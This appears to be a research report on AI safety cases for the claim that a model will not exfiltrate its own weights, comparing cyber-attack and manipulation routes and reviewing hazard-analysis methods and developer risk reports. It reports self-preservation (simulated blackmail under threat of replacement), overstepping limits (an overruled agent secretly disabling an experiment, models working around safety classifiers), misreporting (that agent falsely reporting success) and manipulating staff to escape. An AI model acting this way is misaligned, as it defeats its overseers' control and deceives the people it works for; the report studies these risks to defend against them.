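# Splitting a safety case by threat vector: manipulation and cyber-attack as separate routes to self-exfiltration

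## Safety cases and the claim that a model will not copy out its weights

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the practice to Britain's nuclear industry, which formally adopted it in 1965. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) lists defence and car-making among the other sectors where it is most prominent. Since 2024, researchers and some developers have been trying to adapt the method to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

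A developer may want to use a safety case to argue that its model will not copy its own weights, the numbers that make up the model, out of the company. A model could do so by exploiting weaknesses in software, networks or access controls. It could also get an employee to copy the files or to grant it access that it should not have. The developer has to decide whether to cover both routes in one argument or to make a separate argument for each.

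*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) breaks a safety case into four parts. The objectives define "safe enough". The scope states the conditions under which the case holds, including which model it covers, who can use it and which safeguards are running. The evidence consists of material such as test results and expert reports, and the arguments explain why that evidence shows that the system meets the objectives. The developer has the burden of proof because the reader starts by assuming that the system is unsafe. A developer who shows that it followed every recommended testing procedure must still explain why a model that passed is unlikely to do harm. Typically the developer writes the case before a major decision, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and a board or a regulator decides.

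Safety cases have long been used, but Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that they work, although most practitioners think they do. They also cite critics who say safety cases create a false sense of assurance. Feakins and colleagues criticize how AI researchers have borrowed the idea. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe to fly because of careful decisions throughout its design, rather than because the finished engine passed its tests. AI safety cases mostly start from the finished model. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, written for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Buhl, Hilton and colleagues concede that they cannot yet write a full and correct safety case for a frontier system. Researchers have so far produced mostly sketches and templates.

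### Claims, arguments and evidence

Suppose two parents with a garden pool want to satisfy themselves that their toddler will not reach the water alone this summer. That is their top claim, the statement the whole case is meant to prove. They can think of two ways in, so they split the claim into two sub-claims: the child will not get through the gate, and the child will not get over the fence. Their evidence is a record of twenty failed attempts at the latch and the height of the fence. The argument is the reasoning that joins these pieces: the child can reach the pool only through the gate or over the fence, neither is passable, and so the child will not reach it.

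The argument depends on the word "only". If the kitchen door also opens onto the pool, both sub-claims can be true and the top claim false. The latch test checked whether a child's fingers could open the gate, so it doesn't cover the judgement of a visitor who holds the gate open because the child asked.

Engineers usually draw such arguments as diagrams, in one of two notations. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* sets out the simpler one, which Adelard developed. In CAE, a claim is a statement that a reader can assess as true or false, an argument describes how the claim is supported, and evidence is a reference to something like a reliability report. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which began at the University of York in the early 1990s, has more symbols. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) sets out its rules.

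| The pool | In CAE | In GSN |
|---|---|---|
| The child will not reach the water alone this summer | Claim | Goal (rectangle) |
| Take each way in and show that it is closed | Argument | Strategy (parallelogram) |
| Record of the latch test | Evidence | Solution (circle) |
| There is no other way in | Side-claim | Assumption (oval marked "A"), or a further goal |

A safety case can treat the statement in the last row as an assumption or as a claim that needs support. In an introductory example from SCSC, the statement "All credible hazards have been identified" is attached to the strategy as an assumption, which the standard defines as an intentionally unsubstantiated statement. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), a CAE template for the risk that a model helps cyber-attackers, makes the equivalent statement a claim and expects the developer to support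 it, typically with third-party assessments. This report uses "completeness claim" for the claim that the listed sub-claims cover every relevant way in which the top claim could fail.

An author who places two sub-goals under a goal in the diagram asserts that the goal is true if both sub-goals are, but SCSC warns that using the notation does not establish this. Authors also leave out steps. Feakins and colleagues fault the template by Goemans and colleagues for supporting the claim that the model poses no risk of novel kinds of cyber-attack with evidence but no argument connecting the two. Adelard permits this where the approach is straightforward or the audience understands it well. Neither condition is likely to hold for attacks that nobody has yet seen, so the criticism seems fair.

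### Weights and internal deployment

A model's weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that training adjusts to improve the model's performance. Anyone who has the files containing the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model or train it further, without the developer's monitoring. Self-exfiltration occurs when the model itself causes its weights to be copied to a place its developer does not control. An outside hacker, or an employee acting on their own initiative, could also steal the weights, but a developer needs different evidence to rule that out.

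Escape matters chiefly because the developer cannot recall the copy. Goemans and colleagues make this point about openly released models, which a developer cannot effectively take offline because others can copy and redistribute them. In *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025) write that an escaped model could spread itself across the internet, gather resources and go on to cyberwarfare or biological weapons. This scenario is based on earlier threat modelling and would require several further failures after the weights had left.

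A safety case can treat the escape itself as the unacceptable outcome, so that it need not cover what happens afterwards. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) has developers turn the vague claim that a system "won't cause a catastrophe" into concrete claims, such as that the weights will not leave the server. Later work at AISI builds on the paper's six-step framework.

Dassanayake and colleagues focus on internal deployment, in which a company uses a model for its own coding, research and advice about decisions, whether or not it has released the model to the public. They expect companies to use future frontier models this way first. Employees give the model instructions, read its analyses and act on its suggestions, and some have access rights that the model lacks. The worry is that the model may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues a goal contrary to that of its developers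 or users. Company policy does not always cover internal deployment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 applies its risk assessment to models that the company has deployed externally, and only "in some cases internally", for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight.

### Inability, control and trustworthiness

A developer who claims that a model will not exfiltrate its weights needs to justify the claim. Clymer and colleagues sort the possible justifications by the assumptions about the model behind each one, and Dassanayake and colleagues adopt the first three of these categories.

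An inability argument is an argument that the model could not cause the outcome even if it tried and nothing stood in its way. Clymer and colleagues require that the model be incapable even on an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power. The usual evidence is that the model fails tests in which evaluators do their best to draw out a dangerous skill, including by training the model further.

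In a control argument, the developer claims that safeguards around the model would prevent the outcome even if the model tried to cause it. To test this, the developer assumes the worst about the model's intentions and asks a red team (people who play the attacker) to search for a strategy that gets past the safeguards.

In a trustworthiness argument, the developer argues that the model would not try to cause the outcome even if it could. The developer must provide evidence of good behaviour in a wide range of circumstances and show that it will extend to untested ones. Dassanayake and colleagues consider current evidence of this kind insufficient for highly capable models.

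Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely mostly on inability arguments at first, then on control, then on trustworthiness as models grow stronger. After these they foresee a fourth category, deference, in which people rely on the word of AI advisers that have earned credibility. Developers need the later arguments because the earlier ones stop holding as models improve. The inability argument fails once the model can do the dangerous thing. The control argument holds for longer, but it depends on a red team that finds attacks at least as well as the model would. Dassanayake and colleagues point out that this assumption becomes hard to justify once the model's abilities are comparable to those of human experts.

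Developers have to judge for each new model whether a safety case can still rest on its lack of capability. AISI wrote in 2024 that existing models lacked the capabilities for severe risks such as irreversible loss of human control, so arguments from capability tests sufficed. In November of that year, Anthropic called lack of capability probably the cleanest argument for the models of the day. It then sketched three safety cases for a hypothetical model too capable for that argument, and judged that none of them fully succeeded. In July 2025, Dassanayake and colleagues still thought that a safety case covering manipulation could rest on inability for the systems of the time. The judgement can also differ between claims about the same model, since a model may be good at programming and poor at persuasion, or the reverse.

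### The two-branch diagram

Dassanayake and colleagues present their proposal as a fragment of a safety case in CAE notation, with claims in ovals and arguments in rounded rectangles. The top claim is that the model itself will not exfiltrate its weights. A developer would normally attach a tolerance to this claim, such as a probability of exfiltration of at most one in a million per year. The claim does not cover theft by others. It may be part of a broader claim that the weights will not leave the company by any means. A safety case for the broader claim would also need branches for outside intruders and disloyal staff.

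The argument beneath the top claim is divided by threat vector, or route, meaning a distinct mechanism by which the unacceptable outcome could occur. One sub-claim is that the model will not exfiltrate its weights by cyber-attack, which exploits only technical weaknesses and does not involve persuading or deceiving anyone. The paper treats this as the standard consideration. It adds a second sub-claim, highlighted in red, that the model will not exfiltrate its weights by a manipulation attack, in which it tries to reach its end by changing what people decide. A developer can support this second sub-claim by arguing inability, control or trustworthiness. The paper recommends that developers who list the routes to an unacceptable outcome consider whether manipulation is a distinct mechanism and, if it is, address it separately.

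The paper sorts the conduct covered by the second sub-claim into three types. Incentivisation changes what the target stands to gain or lose, through positive incentives (inducement) or negative ones (coercion). Persuasion changes the target's beliefs or values, either by giving reasons that at least look valid (rational persuasion) or by playing on social, emotional or cognitive biases (non-rational persuasion). Deception leads the target to a false belief, explicitly through false statements or implicitly by omitting contrary evidence. Real manipulation often mixes these types. The differences matter for the evidence. An employee who accepts an inducement probably knows that he is breaking a rule, while one whom the model has persuaded may act in complete good faith, so a safeguard that catches the first may miss the second.

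Even if a developer established both sub-claims, the top claim would not follow without the completeness claim, and it is not obvious that cyber-attack and manipulation are the only routes. A company might give a model legitimate access to its own weights for a research task, and the model might then copy them using permissions it already had. No employee would have been manipulated, and whether this counted as a technical weakness would depend on how the developer had worded the cyber-attack branch. Dassanayake and colleagues recognise the same kind of gap elsewhere in their framework. They rate an inability argument based on missing component skills, such as planning, as generally weaker than one based on failed attacks, because the first assumes that the list of skills covers every mechanism the model might use.

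Attacks that cross from one branch to the other widen the gap. The paper's examples of what a manipulated employee might do include raising the model's access privileges and handing over sensitive information. Neither act moves the weights, so a technical exploit has to follow. This mixed attack could fall under both sub-claims, or under neither if the people responsible for each branch assume that the other branch covers it.

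Goemans and colleagues require a developer who splits a risk into parts to show that the total risk is acceptable, as well as each part. If two routes each only just meet the tolerance for the top claim, together they will generally exceed it.

Without the manipulation branch, a developer could complete this part of the safety case with evidence about software and networks and never ask how its staff would respond to the model. The branch requires evidence about people, and Dassanayake and colleagues say that realistic tests of manipulation require human participants. The developer must also draw and defend a boundary between manipulation and cyber-attack.

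## Stating the outcome and listing the routes to it

A developer has to state exactly what outcome manipulation and cyber-attack could both lead to before it can draw a boundary between them. The top claim of Dassanayake and colleagues is that the model itself will not exfiltrate its weights, but a reviewer would still need to know which weights the claim covers, how long it holds and how much risk it allows.

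### Wording the top claim

Companies usually run several models at once, and one of them could copy out the weights of another. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) describes an escape in which the model takes its own weights or possibly another model's. If a company writes one safety case per model, and each case covers only that model's own weights, no case covers a weaker model that copies out a stronger one.

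A model could also escape supervision by starting an unmonitored copy of itself on the company's own computers, without any weights leaving the company. Anthropic calls this a rogue internal deployment and assesses it separately from exfiltration. A developer can reasonably leave it out of a claim about exfiltration, as long as another claim covers it.

Dassanayake and colleagues state their example tolerance, 10⁻⁶, as a rate per year. Clymer and colleagues set their limit for a "deployment window", the period in which the system will operate, and give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe. Regulators would have to reassess the case before the developer could extend the window. A developer using a yearly rate needs to specify what it applies to, since a company that tolerates 10⁻⁶ a year for each of ten models tolerates up to 10⁻⁵ a year overall. Both kinds of limit also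 need a rule about delayed effects. A model might persuade a team to relax a security rule in March, and the weights might leave in November, after the company has withdrawn the model. A claim limited to the model's time in service would not cover this.

No developer could establish a rate of 10⁻⁶ a year from operating experience. If escapes happen at a constant rate λ per year, the probability of seeing none in *t* years is e^(−λt). With λ = 10⁻⁶, that probability falls to 5% only after about three million years. Until then, a record with no escapes is compatible with a rate above the limit. The developer therefore has to add up estimates for the separate routes, and the total omits any route that nobody has listed, however likely it is.

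Anthropic calls the overall sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible" and does not give a figure. In a pilot of this kind of report for the earlier Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) explained that it did not understand the routes well enough for its staff to agree on a precise probability.

The right tolerance depends on how bad an escape would be. Clymer and colleagues recommend lower probability limits for more severe outcomes, citing civil aviation, which grades both severity and likelihood on five levels. But people disagree about how severe an escape would be. Dassanayake and colleagues connect escape to cyberwarfare and biological weapons, while Anthropic argued in both of its reports that an escaped Claude would have relatively little potential to cause irreversible harm. Even a developer that treats the escape itself as the unacceptable outcome has to judge what would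 follow it when setting its tolerance.

### The employee who copies the weights

The broader claim that the weights will not leave by any means covers theft by people, but the top claim does not, so the developer needs a rule for distinguishing the model's actions from people's.

Suppose a model tries to escape by persuading an engineer that it can suffer and that the company is wrong to confine it. After several months of working with the model, she believes this. She has permission to move weights between servers, and she copies the model's weights to one outside the company. Dassanayake and colleagues would count this as a manipulation attack. They describe employees who help a model in good faith after it persuades them of its moral standing.

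However, the claim that "the model itself will not exfiltrate its weights" is still literally true, because the engineer did the copying. Suppose the security team also claims that no employee will steal the weights on their own initiative. That is true too, because the initiative came from the model, so both claims hold even though the weights were exfiltrated.

The scope of Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 raises a similar difficulty. The report covers threats caused largely by the model's actions and excludes those in which "intentional harmful actions by humans play a central role". The engineer acted intentionally and her role was central, but she meant no harm, so a reader could place her case inside or outside the scope. A colleague who took a bribe from the model seems to fall outside it because he would know he was doing wrong, while an employee who approved a transfer because the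 model had lied about its contents seems to fall inside. Dassanayake and colleagues treat all three cases as manipulation.

The company's documents also treat the two kinds of theft separately. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers all its models, lists controls against weight theft among its protections against chemical and biological weapons, but discusses self-exfiltration under sabotage. The engineer is neither a model nor someone trying to make such weapons, so it is unclear which chapter should cover her.

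Clymer and colleagues have developers justify early on, as an assumption about the setting, that the weights are "secure from human actors". Taken alone, this would separate threats from people and threats from models as sharply as Anthropic's scope does. But they also define AI systems as causing a catastrophe if it happens and would have been unlikely without the systems' direct involvement. Applied to exfiltration, this definition clearly covers the case of the engineer, who would have left the weights alone if the model had not manipulated her. It is less clear whether it covers an employee who already wanted to free the model and found that it agreed with him, because the developer would have to estimate how likely he was to act anyway.

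It seems safer to let the two claims overlap. The claim about the model could be that it will not cause its weights to be copied out, either directly or through someone else. The claim about insiders could be that no employee will copy the weights out without authorisation, for any reason. The engineer's case would breach both claims. The developer would count some of the risk twice and overestimate the total, but that is a smaller error than leaving her case out.

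The wording of the top claim should not depend on the model's intentions either. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for the more capable Claude Mythos Preview, covers misaligned acts whether or not the model means to increase the risk. Anthropic expects that an exfiltration attempt would most likely be an extreme workaround for an obstacle in a task. A model might then mislead an employee only to finish the task. A top claim about what the model causes would cover this, but a sub-claim about manipulation attacks might not, because Dassanayake and colleagues define these as attempts by a misaligned model to steer employees towards outcomes that benefit the model and harm the employees or the company.

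### Six steps from the system to its risks

Once the developer has settled the wording of the outcome, it has to find the routes to it. The framework by Clymer and colleagues has six steps, which they modelled on older methods of safety analysis.

First, the developer defines the system and the decision to deploy it. Clymer and colleagues use "macrosystem" for all the models, ordinary software and people that make the deployment work. If a company wanted to use a model as a research assistant, the macrosystem would include the copies of the model, the software that monitors them and the staff who review what the software flags. Second, the developer specifies the unacceptable outcomes, such as weights leaving the server. Third, the developer justifies its assumptions about the setting, including that the weights are secure from human actors.

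In the fourth step, the developer divides the macrosystem into subsystems small enough to analyse, such as an agent together with the classifier that monitors its outputs. In the fifth, the developer looks for ways each subsystem could cause the unacceptable outcome without meaningful involvement from the others, and argues that the probability of this is acceptably low. In the sixth, the developer does the same for interactions between subsystems.

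Manipulation fits awkwardly into this order because the developer justifies its assumption about human actors in step three, before examining how the model behaves. Its evidence might be background checks and a good record on insider theft, which describe how staff behave when no one is trying to manipulate them. If the developer then finds in step five that the model is good at persuasion, it has to go back and justify the assumption again. The framework allows this, but a developer that works through the steps only once could miss the need for it.

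The framework also doesn't specify how the developer should identify routes in steps five and six. For inability and control arguments, Clymer and colleagues leave this to the red team, which they concede is unlikely to think of every strategy. They ask only that it be sufficiently competitive with the users and AI systems it stands in for. A red team of security engineers might meet that standard for cyber-attacks but fall well short of it for manipulation.

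### Methods for finding routes

Safety and security engineers have several established methods for making such a list. The methods have different starting points, and not all of them would lead an analyst to consider someone like the engineer who copied the weights.

To compare the two routes, imagine a company where files can leave the data centre only through a transfer service, and two employees must approve each transfer. The model writes code and drafts the summaries that the approvers read before they decide, and a monitor watches what it does.

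**Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA)**, on which Clymer and colleagues based their framework, starts with a list of the system's parts. The analyst asks how each part could fail and what that would do to the whole system. Usually the analyst also scores each failure's severity, its likelihood and the chance that someone will notice it in time. The resulting table might include a transfer service that accepts a single approval, a monitor that misses suspicious activity and an approver who signs without reading. The last entry covers some manipulated employees, but the analyst can fill it in without asking why the approver signed. FMEA normally takes failures one at a time, so it is weak on attacks that need both approvers. It has most trouble when no part fails. For example, an approver may carefully read a false summary, follow the procedure and approve the transfer because of what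 the summary says.

**Fault tree analysis** works in the other direction, from the unwanted event back to its causes. The analyst joins causes with OR where any one is enough and with AND where all are necessary. The finished tree shows the smallest combinations of events that lead to the outcome. If the analyst has probabilities for the basic events, the tree also gives a probability for the outcome, which a developer needs if it has set a numerical risk tolerance.

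Treating the inputs to the AND gate as independent can understate the risk. Suppose that one attempt a year to send out the weights reaches the two approvers, and that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly approving it. If they decide independently, the probability that both approve is 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶, which just meets the tolerance. But the same model has briefed both of them. If a story that convinces the first approver has a 1 in 10 chance of also convincing the second, the probability is 10⁻³ × 10⁻¹ = 10⁻⁴, a hundred times too high. These numbers are invented, but a shared briefing does make the decisions dependent, and the tree omits this dependence unless the analyst adds the briefing as a common cause.

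**An attack tree** has the same shape as a fault tree, with an attacker's goal at the top and the attacker's actions below. Analysts label each action with its cost, the skill it requires or the chance of detection, then look for the easiest route to the goal. "Get the weights out" might divide into exploiting a flaw in the transfer service and winning over the people who approve transfers. Analysts who are used to human attackers will probably think of bribery and impersonation, so an attack tree is more likely than FMEA to include manipulation.

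An attack tree is less suited to an attack made up of innocent-looking steps, because it would have to list steps such as six months of helpful work. Dassanayake and colleagues describe a model that earns credibility through useful safety research, gradually wins advocates among the staff and asks for more access to speed up the work. Eventually researchers give it access to its own weights so that it can look for vulnerabilities. It can then copy the weights without a technical exploit.

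**Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA)** treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when every part works as designed. The analyst names the losses to avoid and draws a diagram showing who controls what and what information they use. The analyst then asks how each control action could be unsafe. The controller might take it wrongly, fail to take it, take it at the wrong time, or stop it too soon or too late. Finally, the analyst asks what could cause each of these failures.

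In the imagined company, one control action is approving a file transfer. Approval is unsafe if the files contain weights and have no legitimate reason to leave. An approver might still grant it because she has a false belief about the files, and the diagram shows that her information comes from the model. STPA therefore leads the analyst directly to the deceived approver, whom FMEA would miss. But STPA finds only influences that follow lines in the diagram. The engineer's conversations about suffering are not part of any approval process, so an analyst who draws only official channels will leave them out. STPA also produces no probabilities, so a developer with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ would need another method to estimate the risk.

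**Expert threat modelling** is the least formal approach. People who know the system and its likely attackers write down the scenarios they find plausible. It is quick, can draw on recent incidents, and produces accounts that a board can follow. But it has no rule for when to stop adding scenarios, and experts with similar backgrounds tend to overlook the same things.

A developer could sensibly use STPA to look for routes through people, then put those routes into a fault tree to estimate a probability. This still wouldn't show that the list of routes is complete, because each method depends on something the analyst supplied at the start, whether a list of parts, a diagram or an idea of the attacker.

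### The lists that Anthropic has published

Anthropic's risk reports contain real examples of a developer's list. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) present the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for obligations that the company might later have under its own policy. The company assessed nine "pathways" in the pilot, eight in February 2026, six in April and eight in August. Sandbagging, in the first row of the table, means deliberately performing below one's ability.

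| Pathway | Pilot, 2025 | February 2026 | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widespread sandbagging on safety research | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Targeted sabotage of safety research | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Backdoors in code to help future models | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Poisoning the training data of future models | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Leaks of confidential information | Yes | No | No | No |
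| Self-exfiltration and autonomous operation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Persistent rogue internal deployment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sabotage of research at other AI developers | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sabotage of decisions in major governments | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Anthropic left out the last two pathways in April because it had not released Mythos Preview for general use. The omission of leaks is more surprising, because in the pilot Anthropic considered them the least well mitigated of the nine pathways and the most likely to lead to a significant incident with Opus 4. A leak would take little skill, and a few could do serious damage. But Anthropic also thought leaks would contribute much less to a catastrophe than the other pathways. The list therefore depends on how severe an outcome has to be to count, as well as on which outcomes are plausible. A developer who used it for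 a claim that also covered less severe outcomes would have to add leaks back.

The self-exfiltration pathway is much the same in the pilot and in the February and April reports. The model copies its weights to an outside server, sets up the software it needs to run there, and buys or steals more computing power. None of the three versions mentions that the model might get an employee to copy the weights or grant it access. The pilot comes closest, since it discusses tests in which Opus 4 resorted to blackmail, but Anthropic uses those tests as evidence about whether the model would try to preserve itself. Anthropic reports that it could not produce variants of the tests that led to exfiltration attempts, but that it still found the behaviour concerning.

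Manipulation also appears elsewhere in the lists. In February and April, Anthropic mentions social engineering under the targeted sabotage of research and under backdoors, where the model might reassure staff that something suspicious is harmless. Anthropic gives it only a contributing role in both, and does not mention it under either heading in the pilot. The pathway on governments is largely about influence over people, because the model shapes the information that reaches decision-makers. Anthropic's definition of sabotage includes manipulating an organisation's decision-making.

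The omission may arise because Anthropic sorts pathways by what the model would achieve, so a means such as social engineering can come up under any of them. Dassanayake and colleagues start from one outcome and sort the routes to it by mechanism. Anthropic could therefore reply that persuading an employee to copy the weights is one form of its self-exfiltration pathway. That reply would be fair only if the reasons for thinking the pathway safe also applied to persuasion.

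Some of the reasons for thinking self-exfiltration unlikely also apply when a model manipulates an employee. In the pilot, Anthropic cites strict limits on how fast data can leave its data centres, and a rule that two people must take part. Those measures obstruct an employee whatever her motives, although two people may be easier to persuade than expected. Other reasons apply less well to manipulation. Anthropic rates self-exfiltration as highly complex because a model would need considerable planning and knowledge of the company's systems, and it expects a model to reveal the attempt in its written reasoning. An engineer whose job is to move weights already has the knowledge and can do the planning. The model would need only to persuade her, and its reasoning might look like an ordinary conversation about ethics.

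Anthropic grades each reason by how much it contributes to the company's confidence that a pathway is safe. For self-exfiltration, several grades have fallen as the models have become more capable.

| Reason for confidence | Pilot (Opus 4) | February 2026 (Opus 4.6) | April 2026 (Mythos Preview) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is unlikely to try | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Monitoring would detect an attempt | Strong | Moderate | Weak |
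| Security protects the weights | Moderate | Weak | Weak |
| An escape would do limited harm | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

By April, only the first and last rows were still graded moderate. The last row concerns what happens after the weights have left, so it supports Anthropic's conclusion about major harm but not a claim that the weights will not leave. A developer who used this evidence for the top claim of Dassanayake and colleagues would therefore depend mainly on the model not trying to exfiltrate itself. In April, Anthropic judged that its barriers made any given attempt "somewhat unlikely to succeed", which implies a chance of success far above one in a million.

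### Arguing that nothing is missing

One way to make a list of routes complete is to divide the possibilities so that they are exhaustive by definition. For example, every escape either involves a person whom the model has influenced or does not, so the claim of completeness needs no evidence. The division into manipulation and cyber-attack is not exhaustive, since a model that misuses its existing permissions may fit neither branch. But the second branch of the exhaustive division includes every escape that doesn't involve an influenced person, and nobody can design a test that covers all of them.

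A developer can instead keep the named mechanisms and add a residual claim, a sub-claim that covers any routes not on the list. The safety case template by Goemans and colleagues for AI-assisted cyber-attacks does something similar, separating known kinds of attack from novel ones and including a claim about the novel ones. A developer can test a model on known attacks, but a claim about novel ones has to rest on more general evidence, such as limits on the model's abilities.

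Anthropic ends each of its lists with a short section called "Other pathways". In all three reports, it says that it does not believe the space of risks is deeply understood and that it will not argue that its list is sufficient. It makes a narrower claim instead. In the 2025 pilot, it claimed that, for any sabotage pathway that poses severe risks, the evidence in the report can support an argument that the company has largely mitigated it. In February and April 2026, it claimed that the listed pathways, together with others that have similar risk factors and are addressed by similar measures, cover "the vast majority of relevant risk".

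The pilot's version is stronger than it looks, since it also covers pathways that no one has thought of. The later version covers only the "vast majority", which allows for some being missed. If Anthropic could put a number on that phrase, it could calculate an upper limit on the total probability. Suppose the covered pathways carry at least a share *p* of the total, and the developer has shown that together they contribute at most *c*. The total is then at most *c*/*p*. With *p* = 0.95 and *c* = 9.5 × 10⁻⁷, it is at most 10⁻⁶. But nobody can measure *p* without knowing how much probability the missing pathways carry.

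The word "similar" extends the claim to unlisted pathways that the same measures would stop, and the reader has to judge case by case which ones those are. For example, persuading an engineer to copy the weights has a similar result to the self-exfiltration pathway, but the model has to do mostly different things to achieve it.

In August 2026 Anthropic gave the remainder a place of its own. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* dates the report to 14 August and its coverage to the period up to 15 July. In it, Anthropic divides the expected catastrophic harm from misaligned models into three terms:

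*total harm = harm through the eight pathways + harm through any other pathway + harm from misalignment that someone has deliberately engineered*

The first two terms cover unintended misalignment. Anthropic separately claims that the second term is low, arguing that its threat modelling is sufficient.

This is an improvement, because a reviewer can now challenge the residual claim directly. The support for it is still thin, since it amounts to saying that Anthropic looked carefully for other pathways and did not find any that changed its view. The second term also covers only outcomes missing from the list, not overlooked means of reaching a listed outcome, so it would not necessarily cover the persuaded engineer. Her act ends in exfiltration, which is on the list, so it belongs to the first term, where the reasons for confidence may not apply to her case.

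Developers could get better evidence of whether their list of routes is complete by having separate teams draw up lists independently, then comparing them with a method ecologists use to estimate the size of animal populations. If one team finds 20 routes, another finds 15 and 12 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 ÷ 12 = 25. Together the teams have found 23 different routes, so about two are probably missing. The estimate assumes that the teams search independently and that all routes are equally easy to find. Two teams of security engineers would tend to find the same software flaws and miss the same forms of persuasion, so their lists would overlap heavily and the estimate would be too low. Including someone who studies fraud or how intelligence services recruit people would help.

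The other option is to rely on barriers that work regardless of the route. Any escape has to move the weights, which are very large files, out of systems the company controls. A limit on outgoing data therefore applies equally to a model that has found a software flaw, a model that misuses its permissions and an engineer acting out of conscience. This is probably the best support a developer can offer for a residual claim, because it does not require anyone to have thought of the route in advance. But the limit has to stay in place, and a model could try to persuade whoever has the authority to raise it.

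## Deciding whether manipulation needs its own claim

A limit on outgoing data protects against many routes at once, but it leaves open which routes need their own argument. Dassanayake and colleagues think manipulation does, for three reasons: a misaligned model working inside a company is likely to attempt it, the attempt is likely to succeed if the company has no defences designed for it, and success could lead to a catastrophe.

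With the example tolerance of 10⁻⁶, manipulation would need its own claim even if the first two premises were much weaker. Let *a* be the probability that a model tries to get its weights out by manipulating staff in a given year, and *s* the probability that it succeeds if it tries. The route then adds *a* × *s* to the total risk. If both are 1%, it adds 10⁻⁴, a hundred times the tolerance. To leave manipulation out, a developer would have to show that *a* × *s* was far below 10⁻⁶, which would take the same argument as a separate claim.

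### Evidence that models are willing

People often mistake evidence about *a* for evidence about *s*. Google DeepMind (2026) measures propensity (whether a model tries to manipulate people) separately from efficacy (whether its attempts succeed), and a model can have either without the other.

The best-known evidence of willingness to manipulate concerns Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. In simulated scenarios where it faced replacement, it attempted to blackmail an engineer 84% of the time. Dassanayake and colleagues also cite an experiment in which models trained on user feedback learned to give harmful encouragement to vulnerable users, who then rated them well, while behaving properly with everyone else. Training had rewarded those models for good ratings, so they could learn to manipulate users without needing a plan to escape.

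No real engineer took part in the blackmail scenarios, so the 84% rate doesn't show whether the threat would have worked. That rate also comes from an old model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, reports a rate near zero on the blackmail test and on two similar tests, about sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

The newer model may have recognised the test. Anthropic tried to rule this out by finding patterns in the model's internal activity that distinguish tests from ordinary use, and suppressing them while the model worked through the scenarios. The rates stayed near zero, but the suppression was only partly successful. Anthropic still found signs of unspoken awareness in a fairly high share of the blackmail runs when it used a second technique to interpret the model's internal activity. That share may be an overestimate, since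 a run counted if any of 50 sampled points suggested awareness. Anthropic also calls the scenario fairly contrived. The improvement on this test is large, but it is weak evidence about how the model would behave in a situation it believed was real.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran simulations with models from six developers to look for failures that the old tests would miss. They found four kinds. In one, models coached people to disclose confidential information, which is close to a manipulation attack because the model acts through someone else.

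Another scenario was set in a fictional AI lab, where Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro worked as a research agent. After the project lead overruled its objection to an experiment, the agent secretly disabled the part it objected to and reported that the run had succeeded. It admitted what it had done only when she asked direct questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened without permission in 19 of 20 runs and concealed it in 11. Of the other eleven models, only one concealed an intervention, and it did so once.

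Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these figures, because they adjusted the scenario while testing it on a few models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even a model that never misbehaves in 20 runs could have a true misbehavior rate of up to about 16%, by the method they use for their error bars.

At least one autonomous agent has tried to coerce a real person. After a maintainer of matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts, rejected the agent's code, it published a personal attack on him to pressure him into reversing the decision. The stakes were trivial compared with an escape, but Lynch and colleagues treat the incident as a warning sign.

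The evidence from inside a developer is milder. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. The model was trying to finish the user's task, and Anthropic found no long-running strategic deception. But a rate per output is hard to compare with a tolerance per year. At that rate, a company whose staff requested ten million outputs a year could see up to 1,000 such cases.

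The evidence therefore supports a modest version of the first premise, that some models sometimes deceive or pressure people to get past an obstacle, at least in simulations. None of it shows a model manipulating its developer's staff in order to escape. It gives no usable figure for *a*, but it does make it hard to argue that *a* is negligible.

### Evidence that attempts would succeed

Models match or beat people at persuasion in some controlled studies. But Dassanayake and colleagues acknowledge that, when they wrote, nobody had tested a model that used manipulation to pursue a misaligned goal such as exfiltration. Their second premise is a forecast for the next few years, so the evidence for it is indirect.

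Part of that evidence concerns AI companies. Their staff work under intense competitive pressure, which a model could use to justify a risky shortcut, and their work is technical enough that a colleague may not notice a false statement. Other evidence concerns the model, which doesn't tire, talks to a great many people, and can use what it has learned about each one.

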